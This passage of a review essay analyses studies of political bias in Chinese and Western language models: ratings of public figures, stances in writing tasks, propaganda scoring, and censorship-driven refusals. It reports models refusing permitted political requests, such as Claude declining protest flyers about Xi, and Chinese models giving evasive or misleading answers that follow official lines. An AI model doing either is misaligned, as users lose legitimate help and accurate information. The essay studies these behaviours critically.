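DeepSeek's consistent rejection of the coup rumour is also ambiguous. Chang and colleagues attribute it to censorship, and a Chinese developer would have good reason to suppress such a rumour. But the rumour is false, and DeepSeek rejected the false claim that Macron's wife is transgender just as consistently. A rule against attacks on people, or knowledge of the facts, would produce the same result. One damaging statement per leader is too few to separate these explanations.

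### Describing a person without giving an opinion

People are more likely to ask a chatbot who somebody is than to ask it to rate a president from 1 to 5. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) therefore began with an ordinary request for information and looked for a judgement in the answer. For their revised preprint, they questioned 19 models, four of them Chinese, in November and December 2024. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study has since been published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

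The preprint illustrates its two-stage method with Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked surveillance documents in 2013. In the first stage, the researchers gave Claude only the request "Tell me about Edward Snowden." It replied with a factual summary, noting that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor.

In the second stage, they showed the summary to the same model in a new conversation, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude chose "neutral", which counts as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

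In the new conversation, the model no longer has to judge the person itself. Buyl and colleagues tried several other designs, including asking the model to evaluate the person morally, which often led to refusals. Presenting the text as someone else's work reduced refusals considerably.

They repeated the procedure in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) for 3,991 people from a database of Wikipedia biographies. All were born after 1850, lived until at least 1920 and have a Wikipedia summary in each of the six languages. More than half are politicians or soldiers, but the researchers also included very famous people from other fields, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku. Western figures, especially Americans, are overrepresented.

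To find patterns across so many people, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign ideological tags from a list of 61, adapted from a scheme that political scientists use for party manifestos. Many tags come in opposed pairs, such as a positive and a negative attitude to the European Union, and the researchers added pairs for China and Russia. Snowden's tags include human rights, a negative attitude to the United States and a positive attitude to Russia. The last is doubtful, since Russia granted him asylum while he faced charges at home. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that some tags are wrong, but random errors would tend to hide differences between models rather than create them. A systematic bias from using an American model and English texts would be more serious.

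The researchers also checked each description against Wikipedia and discarded the responses, about 14 per cent, that described the wrong person or were refusals. This is sensible for obscure figures, but it has a drawback in a study of China: if a Chinese model refuses to describe a dissident, that person drops out of its averages and the refusal doesn't count as a difference.

### A map of the models

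Buyl and colleagues treat each combination of model and language as a separate respondent, so GPT-4o in French and GPT-4o in Chinese count as two. They average each respondent's ratings of the people who share a tag, which gives 61 numbers per respondent. They then reduce these numbers to two main components with principal component analysis, which Barmettler also used for his Swiss map.

The first component accounts for 54.7 per cent of the variation. It runs from favourable ratings of people associated with progressive and pluralist ideas to favourable ratings of conservative nationalists. Respondents in English, French and Spanish are mostly on the progressive side, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian on the other. The second component accounts for 11.3 per cent. Respondents at one end rate critics of China relatively well, and those at the other favour people associated with free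 markets and a world order with several great powers.

These percentages describe how the differences are distributed, not how large they are. If all the models gave nearly identical ratings, the first component could still account for 54.7 per cent of the remaining variation. The axes also come from the models' own ratings, so the map spreads the models along whatever divides them most. The Swiss map avoids this because its axes come from politicians.

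The researchers compared the two extremes, Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings mainly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings mainly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

This result rests on few ratings per person, at most four from the Chinese models and six from the American ones. With so few ratings, the test that Buyl and colleagues use can't produce a p-value below about 0.01, even if every Chinese rating is higher than every American one. Among almost 4,000 people, chance alone could produce up to about 40 p-values that low, the same as the number of people in their chart. But Hong Kong politicians and Chinese activists fill one end of the list, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the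 pattern is more convincing than any individual name.

Chinese models also differ from one another. When answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen gave relatively high ratings to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model gave them to people associated with economic strategy and central planning. Qwen was also relatively favourable to supporters of the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to supporters of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete internationally.

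That may be right, but the researchers used Qwen through Together AI, an American hosting company, and Baidu's model through Baidu's own platform. The comparison may therefore partly be between an open model and a hosted service with its own controls.

### Whether models reflect their creators

The comparison between Chinese and American models changes both the origin and the language, so it can't separate their effects. Buyl and colleagues also compare models by region across all languages, and there too the Chinese models are especially critical of people who oppose China. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because three of the four Chinese models answered only in Chinese and English, so Chinese makes up a much larger share of their answers than of the Western models' answers. A clean test would compare both groups in English and then both in Chinese, and the researchers have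 published the data needed to do this.

Another complication is that ratings in Arabic and Chinese were higher on average than in the other languages, whoever was being rated. Buyl and colleagues mention that people in East Asia tend to give more socially desirable answers in surveys, and the models may have learned a similar tendency from Chinese text. A Chinese politician may therefore get a higher rating in Chinese partly because almost everyone does. This can't explain the lower ratings of Hong Kong's opposition.

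Each model grades its own text, so two models can differ in what they write or in how they grade it. Suppose a Chinese and an American model write the same sentence, saying that a court convicted an activist of endangering national security. The American model might grade the sentence as neutral reporting, while the Chinese model might grade it as showing disapproval of her. The study would then record a difference between two identical descriptions. Buyl and colleagues accept this because they want to capture both how a model writes and how it judges. But for a user who only reads the description, only the writing matters. Having several models grade every description would show how much of the difference is in the text.

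The word "creators" in the title is also stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers did not try to identify causes, and a developer can shape a model without sharing the views it expresses. Chinese law prohibits content that damages the country's image or incites separatism, so an unenthusiastic description of a Hong Kong activist may reflect a company's legal obligations more than its employees' beliefs. The American results don't fit the title well either. Google's Gemini was the most progressive of the American models and xAI's Grok the least. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, though few people would say these two companies and xAI share an ideology.

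The study is also limited by its age. It tested DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, and all three developers have since released several newer models. Researchers could apply the same method to those with little change, but the results from 2024 may not describe them.

Barmettler's finding that a model's country didn't predict its answers to Swiss policy questions is compatible with Buyl and colleagues' results, because the two concern different subjects. Chinese law and politics give Alibaba a reason to be careful about Hong Kong's opposition, but no reason to prefer one Swiss pension policy to another.

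The studies also differ in language: Barmettler questioned every model in German, whereas the most striking comparison by Buyl and colleagues combines the effects of language and model origin. Some of the contrast between the two studies may therefore come from language alone, but probably not all of it, because DeepSeek rated Xi higher than three Western models did when all four answered in English.

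The Swiss result is evidence against a broad reading of the title, that a model's origin affects its opinions on every subject. Both studies fit the narrower claim that Chinese models differ from Western ones mainly over people and governments in which the Chinese state has an interest. The ratings of 197 leaders fit it too, since the Chinese models showed no special sympathy for authoritarian rulers in general when they answered in English.

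## Stances in written tasks about American and Chinese issues

People often ask chatbots to write about politics, in a blog post, letter or report for example, without asking for an opinion. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built a test, *IssueBench*, from such requests. They searched logs of real conversations for writing requests, removed the subject from each one, and kept 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". They also drew 212 political issues from the same logs and worded each one neutrally, positively and negatively ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Ten models, four of them Chinese, wrote English texts from 1,000 of the templates. One of the ten, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled the stance of each text.

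When the wording was neutral, the models took almost identical stances on most issues. The average divergence between any two models was below 0.03, on a scale from 0 (both take each stance at the same rate) to 1 (they never take the same stance). The two models that differed most were both Chinese: DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 2.5. On 20 issues that an American website also asks its visitors about, all the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. They were on average 0.27 points away from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans, on a scale from -1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour).

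The models differed most on internet restrictions in China and China's political system. DeepSeek and Qwen often wrote neutral texts about the restrictions, while the other models were clearly critical. On the political system, the two Chinese models mostly wrote favourable texts and almost never critical ones. Written tasks therefore give much the same result as the questionnaires, which is that Chinese and Western models differ little except on China. But IssueBench is only in English, and most of its issues are unrelated to China.

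### From news coverage to 36,000 prompts

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted the method to 60 issues about the United States and China, in English and Chinese. They collected 6,382 news articles by searching for "China" in seven American outlets, including CNN, Fox News and NPR, and 6,992 by searching for "U.S." in Chinese outlets such as Xinhua. A program converted each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped articles with similar lists. The researchers then chose 30 issues about each country from these groups by hand. The China issues include the treatment of Uyghurs, investments in Africa and the work culture of young people. The American issues include gun violence, the plan to annex Greenland and export controls on semiconductors.

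Lim and Röttger then translated 100 of the IssueBench templates into Chinese and combined everything:

60 issues × 100 templates × 3 framings × 2 languages = 36,000 prompts

Some combinations of writing task and issue are unlikely in practice, such as writing to one's boss about Tibet. Using so many templates prevents any single wording from deciding the result. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and each wrote one text per prompt.

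Each text was labelled as a refusal or given a stance from 1 to 5, where 1 is only pro, 2 mostly pro, 3 neutral or ambivalent, 4 mostly con and 5 only con. To find a model that could label the texts reliably, Lim and Röttger had two trained annotators per language label 500 of them, with a third person settling disagreements, and then tested six models on the same texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a macro F1 score of 0.81. This score accounts for both missed and wrongly applied labels, and weights all six labels equally. Many of the errors were confusions between "only" and "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score to 0.87. The score was almost the same in both languages, so poor labelling of Chinese texts is unlikely to explain differences between the English and Chinese results.

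The published results appear to use only the neutral one of the three framings. The appendix lists 12,000 texts per model instead of 36,000, and every refusal rate for an issue in one language is a multiple of 1/400, as expected with 100 texts from each of four models. Between 43 and 67 per cent of the texts were neutral, which also fits the neutral wording. The results therefore describe what models write when the user doesn't ask for a particular side, and don't show whether a Chinese model would follow an instruction to criticise China's control of Tibet.

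### Net support by model and language

Lim and Röttger publish the share of texts with each label. A simple summary is net support, the percentage of texts labelled 1 or 2 minus the percentage labelled 4 or 5. For GPT-4o-mini on China issues in English, this is

(6.0 + 5.2) − (21.5 + 11.9) = −22.2

The table gives the same calculation for every model. All its figures are new calculations from the published shares, rounded to whole points.

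| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | -22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | -28 | -11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | -18 | +23 | -6 | -14 |
| Qwen3 | -14 | +28 | -6 | -16 |
| Mean of 2 American models | -25 | +1 | +7 | +14 |
| Mean of 2 Chinese models | -16 | +26 | -6 | -15 |

In English, all four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones about the China issues. The Chinese models were less critical by only 9 points on average, and DeepSeek-V3 differed from GPT-4o-mini by 4. Someone who tested the models only in English would conclude that Chinese and American models write about China similarly.

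When the models wrote in Chinese, the gap grew to 24 points. All four became more favourable on the China issues, by 17 points for Llama, 36 for GPT-4o-mini, and just over 40 for each of the Chinese models. GPT-4o-mini was more favourable to China when it wrote in Chinese than either Chinese model was when it wrote in English. Haslett and colleagues, by contrast, found that language had only slight effects in their value surveys, which mostly covered private morality.

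On American issues, the gap between American and Chinese models is 13 points when the request is in English and 28 when it is in Chinese. The gap also more than doubles on Chinese issues. A model's origin therefore matters more when the request is in Chinese, so the effects of origin and language can't simply be added together.

Two models per country is a very small sample, however. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini and Llama are 24 points apart on the China issues, the same as the gap between the Chinese and American averages. Model size may also affect the results, since GPT-4o-mini is OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 and this version of Qwen3 were among the largest models their developers offered.

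Refusals hardly affect these figures, because no model refused more than 5.3 per cent of the requests in any cell of the table. The refusals clustered on a few subjects, such as Chinese foreign surveillance, where the Chinese models refused 21 per cent of requests and the American ones 1.5 per cent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, that Chinese models refuse an otherwise identical request more often when it concerns China.

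### Language compared with origin

Lim and Röttger compared the two influences issue by issue using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure that Han and Liu applied to survey answers. The more a text's label helps in guessing whether the text comes from, say, the English or the Chinese set, the higher the divergence is here.

On China issues, 22 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's Chinese texts are labelled "only pro", compared with 6 per cent of its English ones, so this label is a strong clue to a text's language. The "neutral" label is almost useless for this, because 50 per cent of the Chinese texts and 54 per cent of the English ones have it. The divergence between the two sets is only about 0.06 with base-2 logarithms, even though net support differs by 36 points. A small divergence can therefore reflect a large political shift, and it does not show the shift's direction.

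Lim and Röttger compared Chinese and Western models within each language, and then the two languages within each group of models. The average divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between model origins, a difference that is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small. When the published figures for each issue are averaged, divergence on China issues is larger between languages (0.11) than between origins (0.08), while on American issues it is larger between origins (0.06) than between languages (0.04).

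The table shows twelve of the 60 issues.

| Issue | Divergence between origins | Divergence between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| China's role in the fentanyl trade | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Chinese cyber-espionage | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Censorship in China's entertainment industry | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| US policy toward Hong Kong | 0.13 | 0.09 |
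| US policy on Taiwan | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| US influence in Latin America | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| China's approach to COVID-19 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| China's push for tech self-reliance | 0.01 | 0.21 |

In the paper's figures for Tibet and the Uyghurs, the clearest examples of sovereignty and human rights issues, the divergence between model origins is about two and a half times the divergence between languages. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which states that language effects dominate on China issues, particularly those involving sovereignty and human rights. On Taiwan and Hong Kong, the two divergences are closer in size. Language matters most on China's domestic record and its image abroad. On Xi's approach to governance, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English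 but most often favourable ones in Chinese.

The gap between American and Chinese models in English is modest on average but much larger for Tibet and the Uyghurs. Lim and Röttger report Cramér's V, which is 0 if a model's origin is unrelated to the stance label and 1 if the two correspond perfectly. In English it was 0.65 for Tibet and 0.60 for the Uyghurs. In Chinese it was 0.91 and 0.94, which means that American and Chinese models hardly ever took the same stance on these issues. For US policy on Taiwan it was 0.55 in Chinese. The three American issues with the largest gaps in English had values of at most 0.29. The average is lower because it covers 30 issues, including some on which the models barely differ, such as sports diplomacy and population policy.

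The effects of language and origin differed significantly at the 5 per cent level on 19 of the 60 issues, when chance alone would produce about three. Language had the stronger effect on nine China issues and two American ones. Origin had the stronger effect on six American issues, including the responses to pandemics and natural disasters, and on two China issues, the Uyghurs and Tibet. Each test reuses the same four models in several comparisons, so a borderline result for a single issue is not very reliable.

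The translations may also account for part of the language effect. "Foreign influence campaigns", the issue with the largest effect, suggests covert manipulation in English, while the Chinese phrase is closer to a movement for influence abroad. The Chinese version of Xi's "approach to governance" literally means his way of governing the country and has a respectful tone. The Chinese prompt on closer ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States includes the word "cooperation", which is absent from the English prompt. These translation differences cannot explain why American and Chinese models differed when given the same Chinese wording.

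### The choice of issues and the American judge

Lim and Röttger took the issues about each country from the other country's news. American newsrooms write about China's spying, censorship and role in the fentanyl trade, and few writers would praise any of these. The negative scores in English therefore partly reflect the choice of issues, and a list from Chinese domestic news, on subjects such as railways or rural poverty, might have produced positive scores. The list of American issues has the same problem because it includes gun violence and Boeing's safety failures, so GPT-4o-mini's scores of -22 on China and +12 on the United States don't show that it favors the United States. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all four wrote about the same issues.

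A text can also be favourable on an issue from one country's list without favouring that country. The American list includes giant panda diplomacy, a China-Japan-South Korea summit, the release of a Chinese report on human rights in the United States, and cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. Pandas, the summit and China-Russia cooperation are among the five American issues on which GPT-4o-mini's texts differed most between languages, so its higher score on American issues in Chinese does not show that it became more pro-American. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the largest shifts were on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea, where a critical text usually does criticise American policy.

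The judge, Gemini, is American and might rate a defence of Chinese policy in Tibet as more one-sided than a Chinese judge would. The human check can't rule this out, because it covered 500 texts on 60 issues, or only about eight per issue. It is somewhat reassuring that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the rejected judges, agreed with the annotators as well as Gemini did on the merged labels (0.870 and 0.866) and slightly better on Chinese texts. But two judges can reach the same overall score with different errors, so the obvious check would be to have Qwen relabel the texts on Tibet, Taiwan and the Uyghurs.

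### Questions that name no country

Most of Lim and Röttger's issues name China or the United States, and almost all the others involve one of the two. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Chinese model introduces political messages when the question mentions no country. Four of the five researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and the fifth at Taiwan's National Defense University. They had OpenAI's o3-mini turn each of 1,200 news stories written in traditional Chinese into a general question without names, places or dates. A story about layoffs at a factory, for instance, would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. o3-mini also translated the questions into simplified Chinese and English.

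DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered every question in all three versions, giving 7,200 answers. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda: agreement with official narratives, selective use of information and sources, emotional appeals and symbols, the treatment of dissent, and slogans or formulaic language. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any of the five. A separate scale for negative portrayals of the United States used the same threshold.

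| Model | Language | Propaganda (%) | Anti-US sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Simplified Chinese | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Traditional Chinese | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini-high | Simplified Chinese | 4.8 | 0 |
| o3-mini-high | Traditional Chinese | 1.6 | 0 |
| o3-mini-high | English | 0.2 | 0 |

Language affected the propaganda rates far more than the choice of model did. Both models' rates fell by about two-thirds from simplified to traditional Chinese and almost to zero in English. In simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged 82 of DeepSeek's answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's, and on economics and finance it flagged o3-mini-high more often. Since o3-mini-high wasn't built to satisfy a Chinese regulator, many of the flagged answers probably result more from the Chinese text on which models train, or from a low threshold for flagging, than from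 anything a Chinese developer did. For example, an answer in simplified Chinese that uses a successful Chinese city to illustrate a point about urban planning could easily score 1.

The models differ much more clearly in their portrayal of the United States. GPT-4o classified none of o3-mini-high's 3,600 answers as portraying the country negatively, but it classified 60 (5 per cent) of DeepSeek's 1,200 answers in simplified Chinese that way. Of these, 34 were on domestic politics or international relations. In one example, DeepSeek presented American budget disputes as evidence of democratic failure in simplified Chinese and as a milder warning in traditional Chinese, while its English answer didn't mention any country. The questionnaires with fixed answers couldn't have detected this, because a model that only chooses between "agree" and "disagree" cannot bring up another country.

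The exact propaganda rates are uncertain. Only one person checked GPT-4o's labels, and although the paper describes samples of 30 flagged and 30 unflagged answers per model, its accuracy figures only fit samples of 15 and 45. Among the 45 unflagged DeepSeek answers, the annotator found one case of propaganda. If that share holds for all 3,488 unflagged answers, GPT-4o missed about 78 cases, nearly as many as the 90 or so it correctly found. The annotator found no missed cases among the 45 unflagged o3-mini-high answers, but that sample is too small to show that the rate of missed cases differs between o3-mini-high and DeepSeek.

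Huang and colleagues' rubric also leaves out American talking points and anti-Chinese sentiment, so a model could favour the United States in every answer and still receive a perfect score. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions and then answered them as o3-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored the answers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered a traditional Chinese question in simplified Chinese, which may have raised its rates for traditional Chinese.

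### Newer models and other evidence on language

These comparisons cover models from 2024 and 2025. More recent studies include newer models but use direct questions instead of writing tasks. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 took the same position on every issue. DeepSeek supported the Chinese government in four cases, more than any other model, and was the only one that did not agree that China fails to respect minority rights. But the French model Mistral supported the Chinese government in two cases, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Google's Gemini all supported its governance of Tibet. Every model changed its stance at least once when the researchers rephrased a question, which is a reason to test with a hundred templates rather than a single wording.

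The evidence that Chinese prompts make models more favourable to China is less consistent in other studies. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares post-trained models from seven families. Five of the seven moved towards China when prompted in Chinese, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.45), and the largest shift was Mistral's. The two exceptions, Qwen and Baichuan, are Chinese. Qwen was already so favourable to China in English that it had little room to move, whereas the Qwen3 that Lim and Röttger tested was critical of China in English.

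*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite effect on Taiwan's sovereignty. Its ten-question benchmark penalises answers that follow Beijing's position. DeepSeek passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, Qwen 2.5 passed three and two, and Kimi K2.5 passed two and one. The paper interprets this as a sign that the developers deliberately aim Chinese government narratives at foreign readers, but ten questions are weak evidence for such a large claim. The differences for Qwen and Kimi are one answer each, and even DeepSeek's could be due to chance (p = 0.14 on an exact test).

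## Direct questions on subjects sensitive in China

A request for a blog post about Tibet leaves a model free to choose what goes into it. A direct question about a jailed dissident leaves much less room, because a reply that avoids the point is plainly not an answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. (Jennifer Pan also co-wrote the analysis of the zuobiao survey, but with Yiqing Xu. Her co-author here is Xu Xu.)

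The subjects came from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch's reports on China for 2015 to 2022, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually before it banned that whole edition in 2015. The list concentrates on what the government suppresses, so refusal rates on it don't show how often a Chinese model refuses in everyday use.

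In 2023, Pan and Xu questioned three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). They added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. Most models answered every question in 100 separate conversations, in both Chinese and English. Ernie Bot answered only in Chinese.

### Refusals, short answers and errors

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between zero (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) and 2.8 per cent (the uncensored Llama 2). Pan and Xu identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", combined with a length limit of 100 characters. This rule agreed with human and model judgements more than 90 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to establish gaps of 30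 points or more, but the smaller gap between ChatGLM and the American models is less certain.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model, and GPT-4o's were the longest. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu call a response completely inaccurate if it lacks the key facts, so an answer about Gao Yu has to mention that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. The rate was about 22 per cent for DeepSeek and 8.3 per cent for both BaiChuan and ChatGLM, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. BaiChuan's rate is probably low in large part because it refused so many questions, and refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate. If the rates are shares of all responses, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave were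 completely inaccurate, and about a third of DeepSeek's. The scoring matched human judgements only 83 per cent of the time, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

Some wrong or incomplete answers favor the government, while others have no political direction. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as one. An answer about internet censorship, which also favored the government, omitted the system of blocks known as the Great Firewall and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". A third answer made a nonpolitical error, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu treat complete inaccuracy as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge that a model may also make up an answer because it had little training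 text on the subject.

### The less sensitive questions

Thirty of the 145 questions serve as a control. They exclude dissidents and repressive events, and Pan and Xu checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each subject. If Chinese models refused because they were less capable, or because Chinese customers wanted different things from a chatbot, they should have refused these questions about as often as the others. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the control questions.

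The published comparison is between the 30 questions and the full set of 145, which includes them, so it slightly understates the difference between those 30 and the rest. DeepSeek's overall rate of 36 per cent means that its rate on the other 115 was between 36 and 45 per cent.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational, compares models at single points in time, and does not establish that regulation causes the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the 2023 Interim Measures and refused far less than the other Chinese models, as one would expect if the rules increased refusals. But ChatGLM also originated at a university, which could also explain the difference, and one early model is not enough to separate the two explanations.

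They also kept the wording fixed. A question that calls Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" might draw more refusals than one that calls him an artist. They accessed the models through the developer interface, but their manual tests showed that the consumer services could also shut down and delete a whole conversation.

### A scale of pro-China lean

Most of these models are long out of date. The most recent broad comparison comes from Vals AI, a company that benchmarks language models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of open-ended questions to 25 current or recent models: ten Chinese, eleven American, and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. The questions cover facts, opinions and what governments should do. He asked them in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese.

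Ozerov defines a response as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government in terms that are positive from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. The scale runs from -1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and mixed answers score 0. Users of the interactive chart can score refusals as 0 or +1, or exclude them.

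That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, sides with Beijing on 30, criticises it on 20 and gives a mixed answer to 10. If each pro-China answer counts as +1 and each critical one as -1, its score is:

- with refusals as 0: (30 − 20) / 100 = 0.10
- with refusals as +1: (30 + 40 − 20) / 100 = 0.50
- with refusals excluded: (30 − 20) / 60 = 0.17

The definition explicitly takes a Western standpoint, and zero on this scale is not a neutral point between China and the West. Mrs Chen, who thinks that Western multiparty systems don't suit China, would probably find many of the "mixed" answers hostile. A true statement can also count as a lean if it is an official position. Under the criterion about authority, a model whose answers favoured strong government everywhere would score as pro-China even if they showed no particular sympathy for China.

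Ozerov's chart appears to list the models from the strongest lean to the weakest. If so, the six with the strongest lean are all Chinese, led by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.8 Max, and the eleven with the weakest are all non-Chinese, with Grok 4.7 last. In between, the groups overlap. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranks above four of the Chinese models, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from China's Xiaomi, ranks below Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

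Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government directly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and human rights organisations. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Communist Party narratives.

A company's place in such a ranking may change from one model to the next. In an informal test, *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, Alibaba's older Qwen3-32B had a far lower bias score than MiniMax M2.7, while in Ozerov's chart Alibaba's newer model is well above MiniMax's. However, the two comparisons used different questions, and the judge in the informal test was closely related to one of the models it scored.

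### Refusal compared with endorsement

Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed the official position. A study that counted only refusals could therefore conclude that most Chinese models now behave like Western ones.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a similar division, based on more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often, in clear and direct terms, while Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave longer, more detailed answers that were sometimes completely misleading. An answer can also follow the official line by leaving facts out. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

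According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (Central European Institute of Asian Studies, 2026), a model can satisfy the Chinese authorities by either refusing a sensitive question or answering it within approved limits. Before public release, it needs acceptable responses to at least 90 per cent of a 2,000-question test. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

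On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. It distinguishes balanced answers from official doctrine, evasion and refusal. *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), on the Czech site Jarvis AI, reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for Mistral Small.

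DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of these questions, so its share of balanced answers can't exceed about a third. A model that answered every question but argued for Beijing in two-thirds of its answers would have the same maximum. The 22-point gap between Claude and Mistral is another reason not to treat the balanced share as a measure of Chinese influence alone.

Aleph Alpha also has an interest in the result, because it sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies in competition with the firms it tested. Jarvis AI points out that the company has published its method and sample answers, so others can check the judgements.

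A model's measured rate of censorship or propaganda depends heavily on the questions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a test in which Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions, in Chinese, to Qwen3.8-27B. An unnamed language model judged the answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions, or 87 per cent, to be censored. Nous Research, a Texan lab, tested the same model and found propaganda in 22 per cent of its answers, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*.

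The two figures don't contradict each other. "Censored" presumably covers refusals and evasions as well as propaganda. The Nous test also covers a much wider range of subjects, and its 803 prompts include free markets, data protection and the environment, according to the Russian report *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*. Both companies offer a modified Qwen as a less censored alternative, so neither is a disinterested judge of the original.

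A refusal at least shows the person asking that the subject is off limits. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a censored event often ask about it to test the system, while less informed users don't get the facts they were looking for. An answer that repeats the official position is in one respect worse for less informed users, because it gives them no sign that anything is missing.

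A refusal is also harder to interpret politically. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked Western models for flyers protesting against heads of state. According to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused to write them against Xi Jinping and the king of Thailand, citing safety. Nicolas Suzor, who led the study, thinks the refusals are partly a safeguard for users in countries where such criticism can lead to jail. It would be a mistake to count Claude's refusal as support for Xi, but a Chinese model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen does serve the Chinese government's purpose.

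It is therefore safer to record separately whether a model answers and what it says. According to a memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, American officials testing Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored whether a model engaged with a question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points.

### Language, stated location and the form of the answer

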